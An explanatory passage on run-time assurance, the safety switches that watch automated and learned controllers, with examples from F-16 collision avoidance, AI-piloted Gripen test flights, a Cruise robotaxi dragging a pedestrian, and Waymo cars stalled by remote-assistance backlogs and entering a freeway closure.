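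Engineers call this approach *run-time assurance*. One such system, on F-16 fighters, compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the ground. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does nothing, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. It waits until almost the last moment, so it rarely interferes. The US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots since 2014, some of whom had lost consciousness. The system needs an accurate map and position, and it does not prevent collisions with other aircraft.

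Developers now put similar limits around programs that learned their behaviour. In May and June 2025, the aircraft maker Saab and the defence company Helsing let a trained program control a Gripen E fighter during three test flights. A pilot on board could take over, and the aircraft keeps its flight-critical software separate from the rest. The flights show that engineers can build such a system, but they provide very little evidence that it is reliable. Even if nothing went wrong, three flights would not rule out failure on more than half of all flights.

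Driverless cars are a harder case, because their usual fallback is to stop or pull over, which is not always safe. In October 2023 another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and, as it was designed to do after such an impact, pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about six metres.

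On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and the company said they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But the cars sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. This fallback worked when a single car needed help, but the power cut led hundreds of cars to send requests at once. The workers fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams.

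In 2026, Waymo's cars entered a freeway construction closure. A switch that measured only the distance to other vehicles and obstacles might not have stopped them. To recognise closed lanes, the switch would have needed its own neural network, which could have made the same mistake.
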